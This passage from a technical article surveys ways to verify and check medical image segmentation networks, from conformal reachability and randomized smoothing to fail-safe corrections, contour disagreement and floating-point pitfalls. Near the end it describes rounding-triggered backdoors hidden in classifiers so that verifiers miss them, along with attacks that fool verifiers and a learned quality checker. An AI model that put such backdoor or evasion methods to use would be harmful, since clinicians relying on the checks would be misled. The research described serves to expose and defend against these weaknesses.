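Calibrating each logit separately would not work for segmentation. A lung X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 logits when the network computes one per pixel. If each has its own range with 99.9% coverage, the probability that all of them are in range at once is only known to satisfy the union bound:

Pr(all in range) ≥ 1 − (sum of the probabilities that each is out of range)

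The right side is 1 − 262, or −261, so the bound is useless. Raising the bound to 99.9% would require each logit to be out of range fewer than four times in a billion, which would take about 2.4 billion samples to establish.

The score in step 3 avoids this problem because it combines all the logits of a scan into one number before the ranking. If the score is at most T, every logit is in range at the same time. The method needs 9,230 samples whether the scan has one voxel or a million. The resulting set is wider, however, because a single erratic logit can raise the score and widen the range of every other logit.

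### The surrogate network and the clipping block

Separate ranges also ignore how the logits vary together, so a voxel can be undecided even if its label never changes. In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025), Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues therefore train a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, to imitate the large one on the perturbation set. Its inputs are the numbers that describe the perturbation. To limit the number of outputs, they use principal component analysis, which finds a few directions that account for most of the variation in the logits.

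The surrogate is small enough for NNV to compute its reachable set with star sets. Running both networks on the calibration scans gives the errors, which are the differences between the large network's logits and the surrogate's. Ranking these errors gives a box that contains almost all of them. Adding every error in the box to every output in the surrogate's reachable set gives the output set for the large network. A poor surrogate has larger errors, which widen the box but don't invalidate the guarantee.

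The surrogate could not handle perturbations in which thousands of pixels vary independently. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, by the same team, replaces it with a clipping block, which needs no trained imitation of the network. As before, principal component analysis first reduces the size of the large network's outputs. The method then takes the outputs for about 4,000 scans and forms their convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For each calibration scan, a linear program finds the point in the hull closest to the network's output, measured by the largest difference in any component. This point replaces the surrogate's output, and the hull replaces the surrogate's reachable set.

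Suppose three sampled scans give one voxel the brainstem and tumour logits (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Their hull is the line segment from (1, 0) to (3, 2), on which the brainstem logit is 1 higher than the tumour logit. If a calibration scan gives (2.5, 1.7), the closest point in the hull is (2.6, 1.6), so the error is 0.1 in each logit. If the calibrated error limit is also 0.1 for each logit, the brainstem logit is at least 0.8 higher throughout the output set.

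But the published algorithm would still label this voxel "unknown", because it reduces the output set to a separate range for each logit, and these ranges overlap (0.9 to 3.1 for brainstem and −0.1 to 2.1 for tumour). Bounding the brainstem logit's lead over the tumour logit directly, as in the linear program for star sets, would settle the voxel's status.

### Lung X-rays and retinal scans

The team tested the clipping block on two medical U-Nets, one that outlines lungs on X-rays and one for OCTA-500, a collection of images of blood vessels in the retina.

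| | Lung X-rays | OCTA-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 512 × 512 | 304 × 304 |
| Network parameters | 14.8 million | 5.5 million |
| Calibration scans per image | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Coverage | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Confidence | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Average time per image | 5.6 min | 9.8 min |

The confidence agrees with the binomial formula, which gives a 0.3% chance of insufficient coverage for 8,000 scans. The results cover 200 test images from each collection. Some experiments allowed every pixel to change slightly, while others darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, up to 15,726 in one X-ray example. Even the mildest darkening partly darkens the chosen pixels, so the original image is not in the set, as in the kidney study. The paper shows the average share of pixels with a guaranteed label only as curves in a graph.

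α,β-CROWN and NNV's deterministic methods ran out of memory on the same networks, on a computer with 512 GB of memory and a 48 GB graphics card. The kidney study's largest finished runs took days for 32,768 voxels, whereas the probabilistic method handled 262,144 pixels in minutes. It was able to do so because it only had to cover 99.9% of random scans.

To see how tight the output set was, the team ran a street-scene network on a million random versions of one image. About 3 of the million outputs fell outside the set, while the guarantee allowed 1,000. The observed logits covered about 53% of the computed ranges, so the set was roughly twice as wide as necessary for those scans.

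The team also compared the basic version of their method with smoothing on 200 street scenes. Smoothing left between 5 and 39% of pixels without a guarantee, depending on the noise, the threshold and the algorithm, while the conformal method left less than 0.08%. However, smoothing's guarantee covers the worst change within the radius, and the conformal method's covers only random changes. Each image contains 6.3 million brightness values, so a random change of total size 0.17 alters each value by less than a fiftieth of one brightness level. Almost any network would keep its labels under such a change, so the comparison doesn't show that the conformal method protects better against attacks.

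NNV3 includes conformal reachability as a probabilistic mode. Tumlin and colleagues tried it on three of the 72 properties in a contest benchmark for TinyYOLO, an object detection network. The mode returned "UNSAT" for all three, meaning that the properties held, and took 111 to 132 seconds on each. NNV3 also uses "UNSAT" for proofs, but here the output set may omit the outputs of some inputs, so the verdict holds only with the stated coverage and confidence. Reporting "UNSAT" without those two numbers would present a statistical result as a proof.

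### Calibrating on the overlap margin

A forbidden-overlap constraint needs neither a surrogate nor a clipping block. The overlap margin already combines all the logits in the critical structure C into one number, so we can rank the margins themselves:

1. Draw 9,230 scans from the chosen distribution.
2. Run the network on each and compute its overlap margin.
3. Sort the margins and take the second-smallest, s.

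With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of scans from the distribution have a margin of at least s. This guarantee covers every voxel of C at once, without a union bound. For example, if the two smallest margins are 0.31 and 0.34, almost all scans keep the target label's score at least 0.34 below another label's at every voxel of C. The software stores only one number per scan, so a full-size 3D scan needs little memory beyond what running the network requires.

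If the smallest margin is zero or negative, that scan is a counterexample, and the constraint is false for the perturbation set even if s is positive. To show only that violations are rare, 6,905 scans without a violation are enough. This is the earlier 3/n bound with a stricter confidence level, which changes the 3 to about 6.9. Ranking the margins also shows how far the network stays from a violation. An output set is worth the extra work only if someone wants to check other properties later without running the network again.

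Like a proof, the calibration has to be repeated for every patient. At two seconds per run, 9,230 runs take about five hours. The confidence also applies to each patient separately, so if a clinic calibrates for 1,000 patients at 99.9% confidence, about one guarantee could be invalid.

### What the missing 0.1% can contain

The guarantee allows violations that make up less than 0.1% of the distribution. If they make up 0.01%, there is about a 40% chance that 9,230 samples contain none of them.

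Violations that make up a small share of the distribution can still extend across much of the perturbation set. Suppose the perturbation's free parameters vary uniformly and independently, and the violations fill a box in one corner of the set. The table shows how much of each parameter's range the box can cover while containing only 0.1% of the distribution.

| Numbers free to vary | Share of each range that the box can cover |
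|---|---|
| 1 (brightness shift) | 0.1% |
| 16 (bias field in 2D) | 65% |
| 64 (bias field in 3D) | 90% |
| 1,000,000 (independent noise) | 99.999% |

For a brightness shift between −0.1 and 0.1, the violating shifts can span at most 0.0002 in total, or 0.1% of the range, which is almost as good as a proof. For sixteen bias-field coefficients, the same 0.1% bound is much weaker, because the constraint could still fail whenever every coefficient is in the upper 65% of its range (0.65^16 ≈ 0.001).

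Random sampling can miss violations that an attacker could find with gradients. Suppose the constraint fails only when twenty particular voxels are all in the brighter half of their ranges. A random scan meets this condition about once in a million draws, so 9,230 samples miss it 99% of the time. If the gradient shows that brightening each of these voxels lowers the margin, PGD brightens them all in one step. It makes sense to run a gradient search as well as the calibration, and to reject the constraint if either one finds a violation.

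VeriVITAL's theory page and *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* both acknowledge this dependence on a chosen distribution. The paper suggests, as future work, a more robust form of conformal inference that would account for the worst of several distributions.

### One vote for the whole critical structure

Smoothing covers every scan within its radius, including those an attacker would choose. To prove a forbidden-overlap constraint, SegCertify would have to certify "not target" at every voxel of C. If it abstained at even one voxel, the constraint would remain unproved, because that voxel could become target on another scan within the radius.

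Voting on the whole structure avoids this. For each noisy copy, the software checks whether the mask has any target voxel in C. If the share of copies without one is p, the same formula gives a radius σΦ⁻¹(p) within which most copies remain free of overlap. Fewer than half the copies can then label any given voxel of C as target, because every copy that does so has an overlap. If the final mask labels a voxel as target only when more than half the copies do, it has no target voxels in C for any scan within the radius.

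Suppose 1,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25 all have no target voxel in C. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.993, and the radius is 0.62. In a scan of a million voxels, this radius covers a change of 0.0006 of the brightness range at every voxel, or 0.13 at each of twenty voxels. Near the edge of the radius, the true share of copies without overlap could be barely above one half, so a vote with a limited number of copies could still go wrong by chance. At a distance of 0.25, the share is at least 93%, and such an error is practically impossible. Checking that the mask still covers the tumour requires a second vote, because heavy noise could make the network miss the tumour.

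*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* notes that the method also works with smoothing over parametrised changes such as rotations, so the noise need not be independent at each voxel. For brightness, each copy can have a single random shift, with a standard deviation of 0.05, added to all its voxels. If 1,000 copies show no overlap, the formula certifies every shift of up to 0.12, as long as no voxel reaches the clipping limits. This is two hundred times the change per voxel certified with independent noise.

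## Can the constraint be checked or enforced on each output instead?

Checking one mask is far easier than proving a property of the network that produced it. If the contour of the critical structure C is fixed, software can check for forbidden overlap by looking up the mask's label at each voxel of C and reporting a violation if any is labeled as target. For a brainstem of 25,000 voxels, this takes 25,000 lookups.

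Checking a safety distance takes one distance transform, which computes the distance from every voxel of the scan to the nearest voxel of C. Because C is fixed, the software can compute it before the network runs. Afterward, the software reports a violation if any target voxel is closer to C than the minimum, such as 3 mm.

Checking each output also simplifies some rules that are hard to encode for a verifier. If a rule allows up to ten voxels of overlap, the software counts the overlapping voxels. To test whether the target is one connected piece, it grows a region from one target voxel and checks whether any target voxels remain outside that region.

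Checking each output doesn't require the network's weights and works with any design, including networks with attention layers. It also tests the mask produced from the patient's actual scan instead of covering a perturbation set. But the result applies only to that mask, not to the next patient's. If the check finds a violation, someone still has to produce a usable outline.

### Running the network and the check in one program

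*VoxLogicA2* presents a tool that can train a segmentation network, run it and evaluate spatial-logic formulas on the resulting mask, all from one short program. The network is nnU-Net, a widely used system that configures a U-Net automatically for a given dataset. The tool's language can also count the voxels in a region, so the forbidden-overlap check takes one line:

```
overlap = volume(and(target, brainstem))
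```

The constraint holds if the result is zero. VoxLogicA2 is called a "spatial model checker" because, in logic, a model is a structure in which a formula is true or false. Here the model is the image, so VoxLogicA2 checks images and proves nothing about the network.

Its published case studies use the logic to outline brain tumours without a network, and don't test a forbidden overlap. The procedure selects the brightest 7% of brain voxels in one type of MRI scan, smooths the region, and extends it into adjoining voxels above a second, usually lower threshold. The table shows the results for twenty patients with high-grade glioma, with 21 values tried for the second threshold.

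| Outline | Compared with | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, one fixed threshold | Expert | 0.828 |
| Logic, best threshold for each patient | Expert | 0.856 |
| nnU-Net | Expert | 0.859 |
| Logic, best threshold for each patient | nnU-Net | 0.850 |

The second row uses the expert's outline to choose the threshold, so a clinic couldn't do the same for a new patient. The last row uses the network's outline instead, which a clinic could do, but the table doesn't score those outlines against the expert's.

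Disagreement between the two methods could be used to flag scans for a doctor to review. The median Dice score between their outlines was 0.926, well above the mean of 0.850, so they disagreed strongly on a few patients. Agreement is weaker evidence that the outlines are correct, because the threshold was chosen to make them agree.

An overlap check is fast enough to run on every output. On a 24-core workstation, the tool computed 840 tumour outlines and their Dice scores in 45 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds each, excluding the time to run nnU-Net. An overlap check requires much less computation than one of these outlines.

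The check also relies on the tool being correct. An AI model generated the part of VoxLogicA2 that schedules and runs the computations, so the developers compared the tool's results with those of the older VoxLogicA. All 840 Dice scores matched to within 10⁻¹⁰. The developers plan to verify the scheduling formally but have so far relied on tests.

### Removing the forbidden voxels

Software can also enforce the constraint by ignoring the target's logit at every voxel of C and choosing the label with the highest remaining logit. If the logits at a brainstem voxel are 2.3 for tumour, 2.0 for brainstem and 0.3 for background, the software labels the voxel as brainstem. This changes only the voxels that violate the constraint, so no other permitted mask differs from the network's original mask at fewer voxels.

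The guarantee holds for every possible scan because no voxel of C can receive the target label, whatever the network computes. It requires no star sets or sampling. It assumes that C is correct and aligned with the scan, and that no later step extends the target into C. Adding a 3 mm safety margin or converting the mask to a different voxel grid could extend it, so the software should repeat the check on the final target.

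The corrected mask may still be useless. If a network labels the whole head as tumour, removing the brainstem satisfies the constraint but leaves the rest of the head in the target. Removal can also hide errors that would have warned the user. For example, an isolated patch labelled as tumour deep inside a healthy brainstem suggests that the network has misread the scan, so its other labels may be wrong too. The software should therefore report what it removed.

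### When the contour is wrong

An overlap shows that the target or the contour is wrong, but not which one. Removal always assumes that the contour is right.

This example uses a strip of twelve voxels, each 1 mm wide. The tumour occupies voxels 1 to 6, voxel 7 is healthy tissue, and the brainstem occupies voxels 8 to 12. The table shows the final target for three combinations of contour and network output.

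| Contour of C | Network's target | Target after removal | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (8–12) | 1–9 | 1–7 | One healthy voxel in the target |
| Too large (5–12) | 1–6 | 1–4 | Two tumour voxels left out |
| Too small (10–12) | 1–9 | 1–9 | Two brainstem voxels in the target |

All three final targets satisfy the constraint for the contour the software was given. In the second row, the network outlined the tumour perfectly, but removal took away two voxels, a third of the tumour. If this is the final target, the planning software has no instruction to treat those voxels. In the third row, the check passes a dangerous mask.

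If a contour misses a slice up to 3 mm deep on one side of a round tumour 30 mm across, it leaves out about 400 cubic millimetres of tumour, but the Dice score is still 0.99.

Undertreating the edge of a tumour may make long-term control less likely, as with chordoma, a rare tumour that can grow at the base of the skull. *A Review of Particle Therapy for Skull Base Tumors* puts the dose needed for a realistic chance of long-term control of chordoma at more than 74 gray, adjusted for the stronger biological effect of particle beams. Most experienced proton centres don't exceed 64 gray at the surface of the brainstem, so when a chordoma presses against the brainstem, part of the tumour gets too little dose.

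*Radiation Therapy for Chordomas and Chondrosarcomas of the Skull Base* describes 58 patients treated with protons at Loma Linda University Medical Center. Of the patients whose tumour did not involve the brainstem, 94% had no recurrence. Treatment controlled the tumour in 53% of those with brainstem involvement, whose dose was reduced for that reason. *Proton and carbon ion beam treatment with active raster scanning method* cites a study of 24 patients in which the difference was not statistically significant and a study of 91 patients in which it was.

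The lower dose probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because tumour size matters too. At Loma Linda, no tumour of 25 ml or less recurred, compared with 56% of the larger ones. *Dosimetric analysis of local failures in skull-base chordoma and chondrosarcoma* also identifies tumour volume as an independent risk factor. The doctors in these studies knowingly accepted a lower dose to protect the brainstem, but nobody weighs the similar trade-off that results when software silently trims a target.

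Using two contours would reduce the risk. The inner contour would contain only voxels that certainly belong to the brainstem, and the software would remove the target label from them. The outer contour would contain every voxel that might belong to the brainstem, and a doctor would decide about any remaining overlap with the target. In the example, with an inner contour of voxels 10–12 and an outer contour of voxels 5–12, the software would leave the correct tumour outline intact and refer voxels 5 and 6 to the doctor.

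### Falling back on a second method

Besides deleting a forbidden label, software can fall back on another segmentation method. In *A Dempster-Shafer approach to trustworthy AI*, Fidon, Aertsen and colleagues (2022) built such a fail-safe for networks that divide MRI scans of fetal brains into eight tissue types. The fallback method smoothly deforms atlases (reference brains with known labels) to match the scan, then transfers their labels to it.

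The fail-safe forbids each label at voxels too far from the region where the atlas places it. At a given voxel, the final probability of label c is proportional to

[ (1 − ε) · p_network(c) + ε · p_atlas(c) ] · A_c

Here ε is a small positive number. A_c is 1 if the voxel lies within a set margin of the atlas region for c, and 0 otherwise. The software then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

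Suppose ε is 0.001 and the network gives the cerebellum a probability of 1 at a voxel far from it. The atlas method gives white matter a probability of 0.7 and grey matter 0.3. The fail-safe sets the cerebellum's probability to zero, leaving 0.0007 for white matter and 0.0003 for grey matter. Rescaling returns these to 0.7 and 0.3, so the atlas method alone determines the result.

If the network instead gives the cerebellum 0.98 and fluid 0.02, and fluid is permitted there, fluid ends up with a probability of about 95%. The fallback has little influence unless the network's total probability for the permitted labels is smaller than ε. The replacement label can therefore come from the same network that made the gross error.

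The method guarantees that no label appears farther from its atlas region than the margin allows. This ensures correct anatomy only if the atlas regions are accurate to within their margins, which Fidon and colleagues tuned on training scans. Near a border, the enlarged regions overlap, so the method permits several labels. It can therefore stop a label from appearing in a distant part of the brain but can't rule out a slight overlap between neighbours.

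The full dataset contained 540 scans from 13 hospitals. The table compares nnU-Net with and without the fail-safe on scans from hospitals absent from the training data. The fail-safe version also includes a rule that makes fluid or background more likely at very bright voxels without ruling out any label.

| Fetuses | Dice, network alone | Dice, with fail-safe | HD95, network alone | HD95, with fail-safe |
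|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal brain development | 86.6 | 87.4 | 1.9 mm | 1.3 mm |
| Spina bifida | 75.2 | 78.0 | 4.5 mm | 2.8 mm |
| Other abnormalities | 82.7 | 84.2 | 3.3 mm | 2.0 mm |

HD95 improved more than Dice, as expected from a method that removes labels far from where they belong. Eight experts also rated the outlines of 50 scans from 0 to 5. The average rating rose by more than 0.32 for 33 scans and fell for seven, by at most 0.32.

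Fidon and colleagues had atlases only for normal brains and spina bifida, so they don't expect the anatomical rules to hold for other abnormalities. The better scores in the last row are encouraging but not a guarantee. Even in spina bifida, the rule for the fluid around the brain can fail before about 27 weeks of pregnancy, because the fluid may form several separate pockets and a smooth deformation can't split one atlas region into several.

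Fidon and colleagues suggest treating a scan as an incident if the fail-safe discards a large part of the network's output. The developers could then correct that scan and add it to the training data.

### Mapping the mask to a valid shape

In *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2020) correct whole outlines of the heart. They define 16 criteria for one MRI view and 12 for ultrasound. For example, the left ventricle must be in one piece, have no holes and, in the MRI view, not touch the right ventricle.

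If a mask fails a criterion, the software replaces it in four steps:

1. A trained network called an encoder compresses the mask to 32 numbers.
2. The software finds the closest match among four million stored sets of 32 numbers. A second network, the decoder, turns each of these into a shape already known to pass every criterion.
3. It moves from the faulty set of numbers towards the valid one, testing decoded shapes along the way.
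4. After five tests, it keeps the shape that required the smallest move and passed.

The guarantee comes from the explicit tests. The stored match always passes them, so the software has a valid shape to use even if every intermediate shape fails. When Painchaud and colleagues used the encoder and decoder without the search, invalid shapes remained for all 18 segmentation methods they tested.

On 1,076 MRI images, eleven segmentation methods produced between 55 and 572 invalid masks each, and the full procedure reduced every count to zero. For ten of the methods, the mean Dice score fell by at most 0.005. For the weakest method, it fell from 0.800 to 0.752, which doesn't fit Painchaud and colleagues' claim that the procedure doesn't lower overall scores.

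On 2,000 ultrasound images, the procedure removed every invalid mask for six of seven methods but left two invalid masks for the seventh. The software rotates each mask to a standard position before correcting it and rotates it back afterwards. Painchaud and colleagues show a failure in which the original mask was so poor that the corrected heart ended up sideways and no longer passed the criteria. The guarantee therefore depends on the software positioning the mask correctly. Testing the final mask again would catch such a case, though a doctor would then have to outline the heart.

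Painchaud and colleagues stress that a valid shape need not be close to the true one, since a well-formed heart can be in the wrong place. For the forbidden overlap between tumour and brainstem, the method would be more useful on the brainstem, because tumours have no standard shape. Shape criteria could reject a brainstem contour with a hole or a detached piece, but a smooth contour 2 mm too far to one side would still pass.

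### Learned checkers and error localisers

Some errors break no explicit rule. For example, a network may obey a rule against labelling anything in the brainstem and still miss half of a tumour. Learned quality checkers are meant to find such errors by estimating a mask's quality without an expert outline, but the estimates come with no guarantee.

Zaman, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, but Verify*, trained a network to predict the Dice score from a knee MRI scan and its mask. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the true scores. They then used one FGSM step to alter the input so that this checker overrated a bad mask, predicting a Dice score of 93% when the true score was 35%. The change made the input look clearly abnormal to a person, but the checker still accepted it.

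As an alternative, Zaman and colleagues hide a strip of the scan along the outline and have a neural network fill it in. If the outline is wrong, the reconstruction should be poor. A fixed formula then compares the reconstruction with the original scan. They could not fool this version and attribute this to the formula. However, a stronger attack might manipulate the network that produces the reconstruction.

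Disagreement between several networks is another common warning sign. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tested it on CT and MRI scans with two types of network, counting a Dice score below 0.7 as a failure. Reviewing the 20% of structures with the most disagreement caught 75% of failures for the first type and 81% for the second. This method could not detect structures that the networks missed entirely, of which there were 75 for the first type and 88 for the second. If the missed structure is the brainstem and C comes from the network, C is empty and the overlap check passes every mask.

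False alarms add to the workload. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) estimates that its method would flag about 35 of every 100 scans, about 20 of them falsely. The paper also cites a learned checker for fetal brains that found 74% of the bad masks, but 45% of its warnings were false.

*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) explains that when a test combines scans from several hospitals, a detector can score well just by recognising which hospitals have difficult scans, while missing the failures within each one. A clinic should therefore look at results for individual hospitals, preferably including its own.

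Error localisers show a reviewer where to look for errors. In *Automated error localisation and correction techniques for deep-learning-based segmentation*, Ruckli, Roesler and colleagues (2026) divided hip MRI scans into small regions of similar brightness. They ranked each region by the network's uncertainty and by how much clinical measurements such as cartilage volume would change if the region were relabelled. The 50 to 100 highest-ranked regions contained about 80% of the segmentation errors.

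In a simulation on test scans with below-average Dice scores, correcting 50 regions voxel by voxel reduced the average error in the measurements from 8.1% to 2.3%, and giving each region a single label reduced it to 3.8%. The simulation copied the corrections from expert outlines, so it didn't measure how quickly or accurately a doctor would work. The network's confidence was a poor guide to the probability of a gross error, but it was still useful for ranking the regions.

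*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that such rankings don't specify how much of an image to review or what share of the errors would remain unseen. It proposes calibrating the warnings with conformal risk control, which is related to the conformal methods described earlier. This can limit the average share of missed errors among patients similar to those in the calibration data, but it can't guarantee that no errors will be missed in a particular patient's mask.

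## What does a proof or a counterexample say about patient safety?

A proof of the forbidden-overlap constraint holds for one scan, one perturbation set, one contour of the critical structure and one network. Patient safety also depends on how the network performs on future patients, on contours that experts draw differently, and on the software around the network. A counterexample shows that the network can violate the constraint, but the scan on which it does so may never occur in practice. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and lists limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

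### From one scan to the next patient

In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, safety guidance hosted by the University of York, Grese and Pasareanu describe targeted robustness, a check that proves a network cannot assign one particular label to any input near a given one. For example, a network that predicts a driver's reaction time should never label a fast driver as slow. The forbidden-overlap constraint imposes the same requirement at every voxel of the brainstem. Grese and Pasareanu note that these guarantees cover only small regions around individual inputs.

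They also describe a way to cover larger regions by grouping similar inputs with the same label into clusters, then formally verifying a region around the centre of each cluster. This is hard to transfer to brain scans, because the centre of a cluster is an average of several patients' scans, and the brainstem lies in a slightly different place in each patient.

Random sampling can also estimate how often a verifier would succeed for new patients. Suppose a clinic picks 300 of its patients at random, and the verifier proves the constraint for brightness shifts around 285 of their scans. The clinic can then be 95% confident that the verifier would prove the constraint for at least 92% of the patient population it sampled. For the rest, the constraint may be false, or it may be true but the verifier can't prove it. The 92% figure no longer applies if the clinic buys a different scanner or starts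 to treat children.

The 285 proofs cover only brightness shifts, so they don't apply to blur from a patient moving during the scan or streaks from a metal clip in the skull. A larger sample wouldn't change this, because the perturbation set leaves out these artefacts.

### Experts draw different brainstems

The constraint also depends on the contour C, and two studies measured how much experts disagree about the brainstem. Heggebø, Hellebust and colleagues (2026), in *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the PRO-GLIO trial*, asked specialists in Norway and Sweden to draw contours for the same two brain tumour patients. They compared each contour with one that five experts had agreed on slice by slice. van der Veen, Gulyban and colleagues (2021), in *Interobserver variability in organ at risk delineation in head and neck cancer*, collected contours from 14 Belgian radiation oncologists for up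 to five patients each. They compared these with contours from a deep-learning tool, manually corrected where necessary.

| Brainstem contours | Median Dice (range) | Median HD95 in mm (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Heggebø and colleagues, patient 1 | 0.92 (0.83–0.93) | 2.7 (2.2–5.3) |
| Heggebø and colleagues, patient 2 | 0.92 (0.87–0.93) | 2.4 (1.8–3.7) |
| van der Veen and colleagues | 0.88 (0.61–0.92) | 4.0 (2.3–15.0) |

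Two contours with a Dice score of 0.92 agree well by the standards of the field. If each has a volume of 28 cubic centimetres, each still contains about 2.2 cubic centimetres that the other leaves out, or about 2,200 voxels at one cubic millimetre per voxel. A proof for the first contour does not cover the voxels that only the second one includes.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of the organ. The international guideline ends the brainstem at the tip of the dens, a peg of bone on the second neck vertebra. Van der Veen and colleagues found that doctors interpreted "tip" differently, so their lower borders differed by a few slices. This may not change the highest dose to the brainstem, depending on where the tumour is, but it can affect the estimated dose to the spinal cord, which has a stricter limit. In 11% of cases the doctors drew no brainstem, so a constraint based on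 their contours would have had no C.

Contours agree less for smaller structures. For the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, the median Dice score in the Scandinavian study was 0.47 for one patient and 0.64 for the other. *Cranial organs at risk delineation* compared contours from 16 centres using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Mean kappa was 0.8 for the brainstem and 0.3 for the chiasm.

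Enlarging C by 2.7 mm on every side would allow for much of the disagreement about the brainstem, but it would add about 14 cubic centimetres, some of which may be tumour.

Disagreement about the tumour weakens the companion requirement that the network cover the target. In the first Scandinavian patient, the experts' tumour volumes ranged from 24 to 75 cubic centimetres, and the consensus volume was 77. If K contains only voxels that every expert included, it can't exceed 24 cubic centimetres. A network could provably cover all of K and still miss more than two thirds of the consensus tumour.

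### What the clinic's software adds

Verification tools analyse a network file, but a clinic runs a longer chain of software. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the analysed file and the program that runs. Developers convert the original network to the ONNX format largely by hand, and nobody proves that the two versions are equivalent. The software that runs the network may merge layers to save time, or choose a different convolution algorithm depending on the workload. Resizing and normalisation often happen outside the network file, so a proof about the file does not cover them.

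Tiling shows how an extra step can break a proved constraint. Many scans are too large to process at once, so software cuts them into overlapping blocks, runs the network on each and averages the logits where blocks overlap. Suppose two blocks give these logits at the same brainstem voxel:

| | Brainstem | Tumour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Block 2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
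| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The constraint holds in each block because some other label has a higher logit than tumour. When the logits are averaged, tumour has the highest and the constraint fails. Proving the constraint for each block separately therefore doesn't prove it for the whole scan. Averaging is linear, so a verifier could include it exactly, but the verifier would have to process all the overlapping blocks together.

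Resampling can cause a violation after the network has finished. The planning CT of the first Scandinavian patient had slices 2 mm thick. If a network works on 1 mm slices, the software must convert its mask to the coarser grid. A 2 mm slice may cover 1 mm of tumour and 1 mm of brainstem, and the software must give both the same label. If that label is tumour, part of the brainstem enters the target even though the network's mask had no violation. Only a check on the final mask would catch this.

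### Proofs that rounding can defeat

Most verifiers model a network with exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so above 16,777,216 (2^24) it can't represent odd whole numbers. Computed from left to right, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because rounding drops the 1. The same numbers in the order 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 give 1. A network adds thousands of products, and the order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes at once.

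Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding error to refute the claims of a complete verifier. They took an image for which the verifier had proved that the label stays the same, and dimmed it until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find the altered image in which the original label had the smallest lead, and made tiny random changes to it until the real program gave a different label. They tested 64 images of digits and everyday objects with five ways of computing the convolutions, and the attack worked in 82 of the 320 combinations. A fast convolution method called Winograd, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

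Jia and Rinard warn that a proof for a slightly larger perturbation set is not guaranteed to leave enough room for rounding unless someone bounds the rounding error. In their experiment, CROWN's looser bounds acted as a buffer, since CROWN could not prove any of the dimmed images robust. But when they chose the network's weights themselves, they could make CROWN give wrong results too.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid harmful behaviour triggered by rounding in a digit classifier. One trigger, for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it again. In that order the result is 512. If the computer starts with the large number, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which switches on the hidden behaviour. Many verifiers account for rounding by widening a range whenever a sum is inexact. In the listed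 order every sum is exact, so the verifier computes a range containing only 512 and misses the 0.

Another trigger responded to the precision of the arithmetic. The network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, and none reliably detected either this trigger or the 512-ones trigger. The 512-ones trigger never fired in the eight computing environments they tried, although a sound verifier should still have found it. A third, easier trigger did fire, and all the verifiers detected it. On the same graphics card, the network with this trigger classified 0.11% of digits correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

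These networks were sabotaged. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the risk without sabotage. Murray tested a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and a Lipschitz limit on the network. For three normally trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only for changes of total size between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. His search found none at sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, which are normally used to evaluate these networks.

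Murray then added a large constant inside each network and cancelled it in the last layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer, rounding can erase a small margin. In a simplified example, the brainstem logit is 0.20 and the tumour logit is 0.19. Near one million, a 32-bit floating-point number must be a multiple of 1/16, so if the network adds 1,000,000 to each logit and later subtracts it, both become 0.1875. The margin of 0.01 has become a tie, which counts as a violation. The altered digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual size were false. For a classifier of everyday objects, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

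Accidental rounding is therefore a small concern for a clinic as long as the proved margin is well above zero. Tampering is a larger concern because ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal it. Murray's certifier calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the perturbation set and requires the margin to exceed that amount. It works only for networks without convolutions, so it can't yet certify a U-Net.

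Szász and colleagues point out that range-based verification is sound if the clinic's computer always uses one known order of operations and the verifier follows it exactly. Whole-number arithmetic would remove the dependence on order. Another option is to verify the program code itself, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), but Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing software verifiers scale poorly to large neural network code.

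The verifier can also contain bugs. Marabou can write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check each step, which leaves less software for the clinic to trust.

### Counterexamples that an expert would dismiss

A verifier's counterexample can also be misleading. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a counterexample found in exact arithmetic may not exist in the deployed network. The first step is therefore to run it on the clinic's own software. If it still breaks the constraint, someone has to decide whether the network's answer is wrong. It may not be, since a small change can turn a sloppy handwritten 0 into something a person might also read as a 6.

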